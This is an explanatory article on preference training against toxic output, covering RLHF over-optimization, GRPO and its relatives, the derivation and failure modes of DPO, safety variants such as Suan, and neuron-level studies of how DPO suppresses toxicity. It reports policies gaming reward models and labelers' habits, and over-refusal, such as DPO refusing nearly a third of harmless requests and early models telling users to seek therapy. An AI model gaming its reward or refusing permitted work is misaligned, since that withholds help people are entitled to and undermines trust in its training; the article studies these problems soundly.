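It is less clear how much the KL penalty helps. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like stopping training early, and the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Lambert, however, writes that a heavier penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence. The experiments are more direct evidence than the general statement in Lambert's textbook, but Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on their settings. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used such a light penalty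 (β = 0.001) that they thought it might have been unnecessary.

Collecting more comparisons increases the real gain surprisingly slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) updated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the real gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K reaches log M, further optimization brings no real gain and may do damage. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the useful divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. The experiment used general prompts, so the numbers may differ for safety training.

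Anthropic tested for over-optimization by splitting its comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. It trained policies against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two sets of scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores became increasingly inflated. This test can miss errors that both reward models share.

The company also found a version of the problem specific to safety. Its policy's harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores could still rise. Many of its early models responded to any displeasure from users by telling them to seek therapy.

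Sometimes the policy exploits the labelers' habits instead of the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarize news articles, and it copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people, possibly because they were checking for accuracy and copied sentences are easy to check. One way to correct the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text is to retrain it on new comparisons of the current policy's answers. Anthropic did this about once a week, and its models improved significantly. But retraining would not have fixed the summaries if the new labels came from people with the same habits.

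Ordinary software errors can be worse. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, a bug flipped the sign of the reward. Labelers had been giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

Training can also become unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, calls RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure". Anthropic cut some runs short because of instability and had the most trouble with small models. OpenAI, by contrast, found that training reward models with 175 billion parameters was sometimes unstable, so it used reward models with 6 billion throughout.

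### What has replaced PPO

PPO keeps up to four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. Much recent work drops the value model. The best-known alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average:

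advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If three answers score 1, 0 and −2, the average is −0.33 and the standard deviation is 1.25, so the advantages are 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the third less likely. But if all the answers are equally toxic, every advantage is zero and the scores for that prompt don't change the policy. With PPO, all of those answers could still score below the value model's estimate.

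Lambert describes several close relatives:

| Algorithm | Main difference |
|---|---|
| RLOO | Compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers in its group |
| GSPO | Limits the change in probability of the whole answer instead of each token |
| CISPO | Caps the weight given to a token's update, so that no token drops out of training entirely |

GSPO and CISPO came from developers of very large models, for which PPO's token-by-token limits can behave erratically. Many developers who train models to reason about problems with checkable answers also switch off the KL penalty, but in RLHF the penalty was still the most popular safeguard against over-optimization in 2026. The makers of the most complex models do not publish full details, so outsiders cannot say exactly which algorithm trains ChatGPT or Claude.

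The source of the reward is changing too. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 on 5,000 prompts, some of them about safety. A larger Qwen3 model graded every answer on a five-point scale, judging both safety and helpfulness on the safety prompts. This is not strictly RLHF, because no reward model was trained on human comparisons, but the policy still learns by sampling answers and receiving scores.

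*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps learned preferences but replaces the single score with several dimensions, so that a policy cannot gain simply by exploiting one of them. The method also monitors training for signs of reward hacking and tightens the KL limit when they appear. A version of Meta's Llama 3 8B trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, almost 15 points more than GRPO with an ordinary reward model. That test does not measure whether the method also reduces toxic answers.

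## How DPO reaches the same goal without a reward model

DPO uses the same preference pairs and objective as RLHF, but it trains the model with a single loss function and without generating text. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, a formula that gives the best policy for any set of rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* rearranges this formula to calculate the rewards for which a given policy would be best. A developer can then adjust the policy until those implied rewards agree with the labelers' choices.

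### Why the normalizing constant cancels

The derivation begins with the exact solution given earlier:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x), the normalizing constant, depends only on the prompt x. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

This expression is not much use on its own, because Z(x) is a sum over every answer the model could write, which is impractical to compute. But the loss for training a reward model, −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) ), depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x) term, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

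The earlier example with three possible answers shows this. With β = 1, the best policy raised the probability of the polite answer from 30% to 60.7% and cut that of the toxic one from 20% to 2.0%. The logarithms of the new-to-old probability ratios are 0.71 and −2.29. Both are lower than the original rewards of 1 and −2 by log Z, so the difference between the two answers is still 3.

Putting the policy in training, π, in place of the ideal one gives the DPO loss for one preference pair:

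loss = −log σ( β log( π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred) ) − β log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) ) )

Each term of the form β log(π/π_ref) is called an implicit reward. It is positive if the answer is more likely under the model being trained than under the reference model, and negative if it is less likely.

Dropping Z(x) loses nothing in theory, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt predict the same labeler choices and lead to the same best policy. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an equivalent that can be written as an implicit reward. Its subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this result.

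DPO's equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, but Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) argue in *Suan* that training rarely reaches it. If they are right, the individual training steps matter more than the optimum.

### What one update does

The gradient of the loss shows how each step changes the network. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, it is the average over preference pairs of:

−β × σ( r̂(rejected) − r̂(preferred) ) × ( ∇log π(preferred) − ∇log π(rejected) )

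The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters that increases a quantity fastest. Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so the last factor raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one.

The σ factor sets the strength of the push. It is 0.5 when the two implicit rewards are equal, close to 1 when the rejected answer's reward is much higher, and close to 0 when the preferred answer's reward is much higher. Training therefore concentrates on pairs the policy still gets wrong. When the researchers removed this factor, the model's output degenerated.

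β scales the whole update and also determines how far the policy must move before the push fades. For an implicit reward gap of 1, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities must change by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, if β is 0.1. If β is 0.5, a factor of 7.4 is enough.

Nothing in the DPO formula refers to toxicity. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) notes that swapping the labels on a pair of answers changes the gradient only along a single line, determined by the text of the prompt and answers. At the start of training, the swap exactly reverses the update. A developer who accidentally swapped every label in a safety dataset would train the model to prefer abusive answers.

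A developer first collects preference pairs, ideally by sampling both answers from the reference model. Software then computes the probability of each answer under the policy and the reference model, calculates the loss, and updates only the policy. When the pairs come from another model, *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends first fine-tuning on the preferred answers and using the result as the reference model. Cherednichenko and Klypa find this workaround unconvincing because it doesn't restore the conditions that the theory assumes.

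### A worked example

Suppose a preference pair contains a civil answer, which labelers preferred, and a toxic one. The table gives each answer's log probability, which is a large negative number because an answer's probability is the product of many token probabilities. β is 0.1.

| | Civil answer | Toxic answer | Implicit rewards | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −20 | −18 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
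| Outcome A | −18 | −23 | 0.2 and −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.403 |
| Outcome B | −22 | −30 | −0.2 and −1.2 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

The reference model is about 7.4 (e²) times as likely to give the toxic answer as the civil one. The loss still starts at 0.693, the same as for every other pair, because the policy is still identical to the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero.

In outcome A, training has worked as intended. The civil answer is 7.4 times as likely as before, and the toxic one is about 150 times less likely. The σ factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.33, so further updates on this pair are weaker.

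Outcome B has a lower loss even though training made the civil answer 7.4 times less likely. Training also made the toxic answer about 160,000 times less likely, and the loss depends only on the gap between the two changes.

The loss can fall while the toxic answer stays more likely than the civil one. If the log-probabilities moved only to −19.5 for the civil answer and −18.5 for the toxic one, the loss would drop to 0.644, but the toxic answer would still be 2.7 times as likely.

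### Likelihood displacement

In outcome B, both answers have lost probability. Since the probabilities of all answers add up to 1, other answers must have gained it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training even though the loss is also falling. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, such as another civil reply in slightly different words, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

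DPO can fail catastrophically even in a very simple setting, making the preferred reply less likely and its opposite more likely. In one set of experiments, a model gave a one-word reply saying whether it agreed with a statement, and DPO trained it on a single prompt. When the preferred reply was "Yes" and the rejected one was "No", the probability that "Yes" lost went mostly to variants such as lowercase "yes". But when DPO trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

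The cause lies in how a language model scores tokens. It represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and summarizes the text so far as another vector. A token scores highly if its vector points in a similar direction to the summary. DPO pushes the summary along the difference between the preferred token's vector and the rejected token's vector. Here is a made-up version with two coordinates, the first representing agreement:

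| Token | Vector | Change in score after a push of (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (2, 1) | +3 |

Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" gives (1, 1), which points towards agreement because "Never" is the more emphatic denial. Pushing in this direction raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it raises "Yes" far more than either.

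For longer answers, similarity between the model's internal representations of the two answers also makes displacement worse. Razin and colleagues measure this similarity with a score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). To compute it, they sum the model's internal vectors over all the tokens of each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the inner product of the preferred answer's sum with itself. Models trained on groups of pairs with higher CHES scores lost more probability on the preferred answers. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other barely predicted this loss.

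### When safety training reduces refusals

Safety data can easily contain such similar pairs. Razin and colleagues took two models that already had some safety training, Google's Gemma-2B-IT and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and an automatic judge identified the refusals. If only one answer was a refusal, it was marked as preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two. For more than 70% of requests both answers were refusals, so most pairs taught the model to prefer one refusal over another.

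On the training requests, DPO cut Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on requests held back for testing. The experiment made no attempt to keep the models helpful, so the drop can't be the result of a trade-off with another goal. Training only on pairs with two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs with two non-refusals.

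This complicates some of the comparisons described earlier. Ranking a refusal that gives reasons above one that doesn't is a natural way to teach a model to explain itself, but under DPO it may also make the model more likely to comply with the request.

The simplest remedy is to choose more distinct pairs. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above their starting level. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when more pairs were kept. Adding a loss term that rewards imitating the preferred answer also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

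The models were small, and the training data contained only unsafe requests. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has worked well for general instruction following, where displacement may often be benign. Their result is best read as a warning about pairs of near-identical answers. DPO makes models safer in several of the experiments below, which mostly pair a safe answer with an unsafe one.

### Repairs for safety training

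Kim and Lee (2024) proposed the earliest of four fixes aimed at toxic or unsafe output, *Adversarial DPO*, after finding a different side effect, that DPO made a chatbot dodge questions with replies such as "I don't know". Their method adds a toxic answer to each preference pair as a third example. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on toxic dialogues that carried a special marker, which taught it to be toxic whenever the marker appeared. The model then generated the toxic answers, and a second term in the loss penalized it for giving them when the marker was absent.

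On conversations designed to provoke abuse, the new method cut toxic replies from 13.3% to 1.2%. Plain DPO, starting from the same model, cut them to 0.2% but gave evasive replies 41.5% of the time, compared with 33.9% for the new method. The gap in evasive replies was wider in ordinary conversation, at 10.9% for plain DPO and 2.7% for the new method. The fall from 13.3% somewhat overstates the new method's benefit, because a version of the model fine-tuned without the toxic dialogues started at only 4.7%. GPT-4 judged the replies, and each model was trained once.

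Balanced DPO changes how strongly each answer in a pair affects training. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that models memorize whichever answer is easier to predict from the request, instead of learning what makes one answer safer. They estimate the mutual information between the request and each answer, which is how much less uncertain the model is about the next token once it has seen the request. They then give a lower weight to the answer with more mutual information. With their settings, if the preferred answer had twice as much as the rejected one, its weight would be about 0.52 and the rejected answer's about 1.48, instead of 1 each.

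They tested the idea behind this by splitting a safety dataset into balanced and unbalanced halves. As in outcome B above, ordinary DPO fit the pairs in the unbalanced half better, reaching a wider gap between implicit rewards, but the resulting models were less safe.

Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct gave safe answers to 80.5% of a set of plainly harmful requests before training, 84.0% after DPO and 92.0% after Balanced DPO. On Mistral 7B, Balanced DPO improved on DPO by only about three percentage points. The explanation is also less well supported than the result, because the new weights alone raised Qwen's score to just 85.3%. Most of the gain appeared only when the team added a correction that keeps the overall strength of each update the same as in ordinary DPO. The team did not test for over-refusal, so some of the extra safety may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

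Over-refusal is the main target of Suan. Cherednichenko and Klypa design the gradient directly instead of deriving it from RLHF. Its preference part has the same final factor as DPO's but a different strength:

σ( log π(rejected) − log π(preferred) − τ )

They set τ to 1. The strength depends on how likely the two answers are now, rather than on how much those likelihoods have changed from the reference model. In the worked example, the strength would start at 0.73 and fall to 0.002 in outcome A, where the civil answer is much more likely than the toxic one. DPO's strength, including β, would fall only from 0.05 to 0.033, so DPO keeps pushing on pairs that the policy has already learned.

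The other part of Suan pulls the probabilities of both answers back towards their values under the reference model, and the strength of this pull is capped. In outcome B, the pull would counter displacement by raising the civil answer's probability again. It would also raise the toxic answer's probability, which may be why Suan prevents fewer unsafe answers than DPO.

The pair tested Suan on eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the table shows averages across all eight. The table includes IPO (identity preference optimization), an older variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, whereas IPO's rises once the gap exceeds the target.

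| Training | Unsafe answers to harmful requests (HarmBench) | Refusals of harmless requests (OR-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples only | 39.6% | 1.9% |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% |

DPO prevented more unsafe answers than any other method, but it also refused nearly a third of the harmless requests, which were chosen because they sound suspicious. In one case, it declined to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching. Suan prevented fewer unsafe answers than DPO but refused far fewer harmless requests. The comparison favors Suan a little, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings and left the other methods on their published defaults. But when they varied β for DPO on one of the models, Suan still refused fewer harmless requests at every value.

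DPO also lowered the probability of preferred answers in these experiments, but unsafe answers still became rarer. Each training pair contained a safe answer and an unsafe one, so the lost probability may have shifted to blunter refusals rather than to compliance. That would fit both the low rate of unsafe answers and the high rate of over-refusal, but nobody seems to have checked where the probability went.

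DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the rejected answer, so a single insult in an otherwise polite paragraph gets no extra weight. *TLRS-DPO* (Ji and Wan, 2026) introduces token-level risk scoring, which compares the policy with the reference model at each token of the rejected answer to find tokens that the policy has made unusually likely. Suppose five tokens have scores of 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5. The median is 0.1, and the median distance from it is also 0.1. If the cutoff is three such distances above the median, at 0.4, only the last token counts as risky. An extra penalty, which grows during training, then pushes that token's probability down.

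Meta's Llama Guard classified 86.8% of the method's answers as safe, compared with 76.2% of DPO's, and the method took about 5% more computing time. It was also less sensitive to mislabeled data. When Ji and Wan flipped a fifth of the preference labels, its win rate on a general test of answer quality fell by 2.9%, compared with 8.7% for DPO. The name "risk" is somewhat misleading, however, because the score measures a change in the policy's confidence and not whether a token is harmful. The penalty also applies only to rejected answers, so it doesn't directly stop preferred answers from losing probability.

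These percentages come from different tests and models, so they are not a basis for ranking the four methods. Suan has the best evidence on over-refusal, and a developer could combine that method with filtering out near-identical pairs, which is the most direct remedy for what Razin and colleagues found.

### Fixed pairs or fresh samples

PPO learns from answers the policy generates during training, while DPO trains a model to separate good from bad behavior in a dataset collected in advance, according to *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026). Using a fixed dataset has both advantages and disadvantages for reducing toxic content.

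A fixed dataset can include answers the policy would almost never produce. PPO can miss a rare threat, but a developer using DPO can write one and mark it as rejected. Kim and Lee's toxic third answers are a version of this.

However, DPO gets no feedback on answers outside its dataset. If training shifts probability to a new kind of bad answer, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment, no preference pair will include it. PPO would sample that answer as soon as it became common, and a decent reward model would give it a low score. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that methods like DPO inherit the limits of their preference data. The dataset can differ from the model's own answers from the start, since developers of small models often train on answers that a larger proprietary model wrote.

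Fresh data don't solve everything. Razin and colleagues had each model write its own pairs just before training, and refusals still collapsed.

Developers can also run DPO in rounds. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) describes an experiment with three rounds, each mixing half of an existing preference dataset with new answers labeled by a separate model. This "online DPO" gets some of the benefit of fresh samples, but it reintroduces a learned judge and any errors that judge makes.

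### Cost and stability

DPO takes less memory and computation than PPO. It needs only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference model, and it doesn't spend time generating text during training. Because the answers in the training data never change, software can compute the reference model's probabilities once and then unload that model. Zhao and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 preference pairs in about an hour and a half on a single GPU.

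DPO is more stable than reinforcement learning, but by less than the early papers suggested. *Direct Preference Optimization* found that DPO, with little tuning, controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarization and single-turn dialogue, but the models tested had at most 6 billion parameters. *BiasGRPO* (2026) still describes DPO as less prone to reward hacking and unstable training than reinforcement learning, because DPO trains on fixed data.

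But a policy can over-optimize its implicit reward too. If the civil answer is preferred in every pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability of that preference is 100%, which would require an infinite gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. A reward model in RLHF has the same problem, but PPO then applies a separate KL penalty to the answers the policy generates. In DPO, β appears only in the loss on the training pairs, and no term measures how far the policy has moved on other answers.

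Cherednichenko and Klypa found that changing β did not predictably control how far a DPO model drifted from its reference model. At β = 0.01, the quality of its answers collapsed. They cite earlier work in which DPO did best at around 0.1 and worse at 1 or above, though Kim and Lee got their best DPO results at 0.9. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes training an ensemble to limit the problem. This method consistently beat plain DPO on models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

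It is hard to tell from this evidence whether DPO or RLHF is better for safety, because neither Zhao and colleagues nor Cherednichenko and Klypa compared their methods with PPO, only with DPO and its relatives. A team with a small budget and clearly distinct pairs has good reason to start with DPO, while one with the budget to sample and score new answers is more likely to catch failures that its dataset does not cover.

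### Who uses DPO

DPO spread fastest among developers who release their models' weights. Lambert's list of models trained with it includes Hugging Face's Zephyr, Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 2 and 3, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B. Nemotron-4 340B has more than fifty times as many parameters as the largest model in the original DPO experiments, so the method evidently works on much larger models. Jiang and colleagues call DPO a standard method as of August 2026 and report that OpenAI has offered it to customers who want to fine-tune its GPT-4.1 models.

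By then DPO was usually one stage among several. *WildTrace* (October 2026) describes a typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, with DPO usually coming after the fine-tuning. Lambert's November 2026 edition describes a similar division, in which preference training mostly shapes style and tastes that are hard to specify, while a newer kind of reinforcement learning improves performance on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Whether an answer is insulting can't be checked in that way, so steering a model away from toxic text still depends largely on preference training, through either DPO or RLHF.

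## What changes inside the network

A model that stops writing insults after preference training may have lost the ability to write them, or it may still have the ability but not use it. Researchers can rarely tell which from its answers alone, so they have compared the insides of models before and after training. Most of the detailed research on toxicity covers DPO in fairly small models, and it strongly suggests that the ability remains.

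### How a transformer builds up its next word

GPT-2, Llama and similar language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. For each token of text, a transformer keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. GPT-2 medium, a version with 355 million parameters, has 24 layers and a state of 1,024 numbers. One part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part contains neurons, 4,096 per layer in GPT-2 medium. The model scores possible next tokens by comparing the state after the last layer with the vector for each token in its vocabulary.

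Every neuron has two fixed vectors, a key k and a value v. It compares the current state x with its key to get a number called its activation:

m = g(x · k)

A neuron computes m = g(x · k) from the state x and its key k, then adds m × v to the state, where v is a fixed vector. The inner product x · k is large when the state points the same way as the key. In GPT-2, the function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. A neuron therefore always moves the state along the same line, and the prompt determines only how far and in which direction.

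Suppose a swear word's vector has an inner product of 2 with some neuron's value vector. If the neuron's activation is 0.5, the neuron multiplies by e¹, or about 2.7, the word's odds relative to a token the neuron doesn't affect. If the activation is 0.05, the factor is only about 1.1.

### A direction for toxicity

A linear probe is a direction in a network's internal states that separates two kinds of text. To find one for toxicity, researchers feed a model comments labeled as toxic or civil and record its internal states. They then fit a vector whose inner product with the state tends to be high for toxic comments and low for civil ones.

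Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, fitted such a probe to GPT-2 medium using 90% of 561,808 labeled comments. They averaged the final layer's state over all the tokens in each comment. The probe classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly.

The probe's high accuracy shows that the state contains information about toxicity, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, the team subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from the state while GPT-2 generated text. The average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.453 to 0.245, so the direction does influence what the model writes.

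The team then looked for neurons whose value vectors point in nearly the same direction as the probe, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Many of the closest matches, which researchers call toxic neurons, were easy to interpret. A neuron in layer 19 mostly promotes swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another in layer 13 promotes "losers" and "filthy".

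### Training on artificial pairs

Lee and colleagues next trained the model with DPO on 24,576 preference pairs that no person had judged. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation by taking the most likely token at each step. To generate the rejected one, they used PPLM, the older steering method, to push GPT-2 towards toxic text, with their probe as the classifier. They stopped training after about 6,700 pairs, when the loss on held-out pairs had stopped improving.

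They tested each version of the model on the 1,199 "challenge" prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection and scored the output with the Perspective API:

| GPT-2 medium | Average toxicity score | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 0.245 | 23.6 | 0.193 |
| Value vector of the layer-19 neuron subtracted | 0.305 | 23.3 | 0.192 |
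| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 | 0.195 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about real text, and a value of 21.7 is like choosing among about 22 equally likely tokens. F1 measures how much the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlap with the real ones. Perplexity rose slightly and F1 hardly moved, so DPO more than halved toxicity with little loss of fluency. (These toxicity scores are plain averages and are not comparable with the expected maximum toxicity used in other tests.)

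Given the opening "You are such a piece of", the original model's most likely next token was a swear word. After DPO it was "work", and the rest of the output described the speaker as a longtime fan of the person's work. The swear word was still the third most likely token.

### An offset that bypasses the toxic neurons

DPO barely changed the network's weights. Each set of weights, including the keys and values of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Those neurons would still promote swear words if they activated strongly, but DPO lowered their average activations on the challenge prompts.

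Since the keys were almost the same, the states reaching them must have changed. In an invented example with two coordinates, a toxic neuron has the key (1, 1) and receives the state (2, 1), so the inner product is 3 and the activation is about 3. Suppose training leaves the neuron unchanged but shifts the state by (−2, −1.5), to (0, −0.5). The inner product is now −0.5 and the activation is about −0.15, so the neuron subtracts a small fraction of its value vector instead of adding about three times that vector.

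Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset. They found that DPO shifted the states entering the neurons of layer 19 in a broadly consistent direction across prompts. They traced the offset to small changes in the value vectors of neurons in earlier layers. Oddly, most of the value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the offset.

Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation. Suppose training adds (0.02, 0.02) to the value vector of a neuron whose activation is −0.1. Its contribution to the state changes by (−0.002, −0.002). That change is tiny, but a thousand such neurons would together shift the state by (−2, −2). GPT-2 medium has nearly 78,000 neurons before layer 19.

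A theoretical argument in *MetaSteer* (2026) also suggests that DPO should produce something like a fixed offset. As in the "No" and "Never" example, DPO pushes the final state along the difference between two tokens' vectors, which is the same for a given pair of tokens whatever the prompt. The argument is exact only at the point where two answers first differ, and it assumes the network is approximately linear, so it supports the offset idea but doesn't prove it.

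The same training lowered Llama 2 7B's toxicity from 0.359 to 0.138, though F1 also fell, from 0.227 to 0.194. The mechanism looked different, and the team describes GPT-2 as bypassing its toxic neurons and Llama 2 as turning them off. In Llama models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate that can shut the neuron off. Both numbers fell for the most toxic neurons, but the team did not find the pattern of opposing changes in earlier layers.

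Both models retained the ability to produce toxic text. Lee and colleagues also showed that they could reverse the effect, fully in GPT-2 and partly in Llama 2.

The changes may be so small and widespread because DPO penalizes departures from the reference model. This explanation is plausible but untested. A short training run with small steps could also leave the weights almost unchanged.

### Toxic neurons explain only part of the effect

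Lower activation in toxic neurons could be the main reason toxicity falls, or just one effect of a broader change. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested which explanation is right in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. Lee also co-wrote the paper, which the team revised in 2025 to cover four models.

Researchers used activation patching to test whether quieter toxic neurons fully explain how DPO reduces toxicity. They set the activations of chosen neurons in the original model to those neurons' average values in the DPO-trained model and left everything else unchanged. If quieter toxic neurons are the full explanation, patching them should reduce toxicity as much as DPO did.

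For each model, they patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe. The DPO training used Lee and colleagues' artificial pairs, and the test used the same challenge prompts:

| Model | Original | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3% |
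| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16% |

Even in GPT-2 medium, the model for which Lee and colleagues developed the offset account, toxic neurons explain only about a quarter of the improvement. In Llama 3.1 8B they explain almost none of it. A stricter selection, limited to neurons that visibly promote toxic words, explained even less. (An appendix to the paper gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would raise its share to 18%.)

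The scores in this table come from Detoxify, while Lee and colleagues used the Perspective API. For the original GPT-2 medium on the same prompts, Detoxify gives 0.545 and Perspective gives 0.453. The raw scores therefore don't show that Llama 3.1, at 0.496, is more toxic than Llama 2, at 0.359.

### Small changes across the whole network

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues looked at every neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction, which is the neuron's activation multiplied by how far its value vector points along the probe. DPO reduced this contribution for between 52% and 58% of neurons, depending on the model, and increased it for the others. Toxicity fell because the reductions outweighed the increases.

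A neuron's contribution can fall in four ways, depending on which way its value vector points and whether its activation starts out positive or negative. The numbers in this table are invented, with value vectors that point 0.5 towards or away from toxicity:

| Value vector points | Activation before → after | Contribution to toxicity before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | 1.0 → 0.9 | 0.50 → 0.45 |
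| Towards toxicity | −0.10 → −0.12 | −0.05 → −0.06 |
| Away from toxicity | 1.0 → 1.1 | −0.50 → −0.55 |
| Away from toxicity | −0.10 → −0.08 | 0.05 → 0.04 |

Only the first row resembles the original account, in which DPO quiets active toxic neurons. The last two rows involve "anti-toxic" neurons, whose value vectors point away from the probe. Some are nearly opposites of toxic neurons, so reversing the sign of their value vectors gives vectors that promote swear words.

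In Llama 3.1 8B, each group contains about a quarter of the neurons whose contributions fell. Patching every neuron in the first row's group lowered the model's toxicity only from 0.496 to 0.488. Adding the anti-toxic neurons with negative activations lowered it to 0.465, adding the toxic neurons with negative activations lowered it to 0.391, and adding the last group lowered it to 0.278, compared with 0.241 after DPO.

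Patching all four groups reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma. In GPT-2 and Mistral, it reduced toxicity further than DPO had, to 0.139 and 0.138. The patch can outperform DPO because it leaves out the neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction. Patching only those neurons made all four models more toxic, raising GPT-2's score from 0.545 to 0.853.

Together, the four groups include every neuron whose contribution fell, so it is unsurprising that patching them all reduced toxicity. It is more informative that the reduction is spread over so many neurons, most of which have no obvious connection with swearing.

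A second experiment tests this more directly, because it uses no information from a DPO-trained model. Yang and colleagues took the original models and changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, lowering those of toxic neurons and raising those of anti-toxic ones. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, which matches or beats DPO in every case. F1 fell somewhat, from 0.225 to 0.196 in Llama. Tiny changes in activation are evidently enough to reduce toxicity if they are made in the right direction and in enough neurons.

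### Where the two accounts conflict

Both papers found that DPO works through many small changes that leave the weights almost intact, and neither found that it removes the neurons that promote toxic text. Lee and colleagues argue that these changes reduce toxicity by keeping those neurons from activating. But Yang and colleagues' patching experiments show that this accounts for only a minor part of the effect, and that most of it comes from the combined small contributions of neurons of all kinds.

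The offset may still be real. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so a shift in an early layer can carry through to the final state and change the token scores directly, whether or not it also reduces the activation of toxic neurons. On this reading, Lee and colleagues were right that DPO shifts the state away from toxicity but gave too much weight to the shift's effect on those neurons.

The patching evidence is stronger than the evidence for the original account because patching tests the effect of changing particular neurons, rather than only showing that they changed. One weakness is that it treats toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 medium into three directions, roughly for strong swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of value vectors pointed towards at least one of them and away from another. The four groups are then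 no longer well defined, because a neuron can be toxic in one sense and anti-toxic in another.

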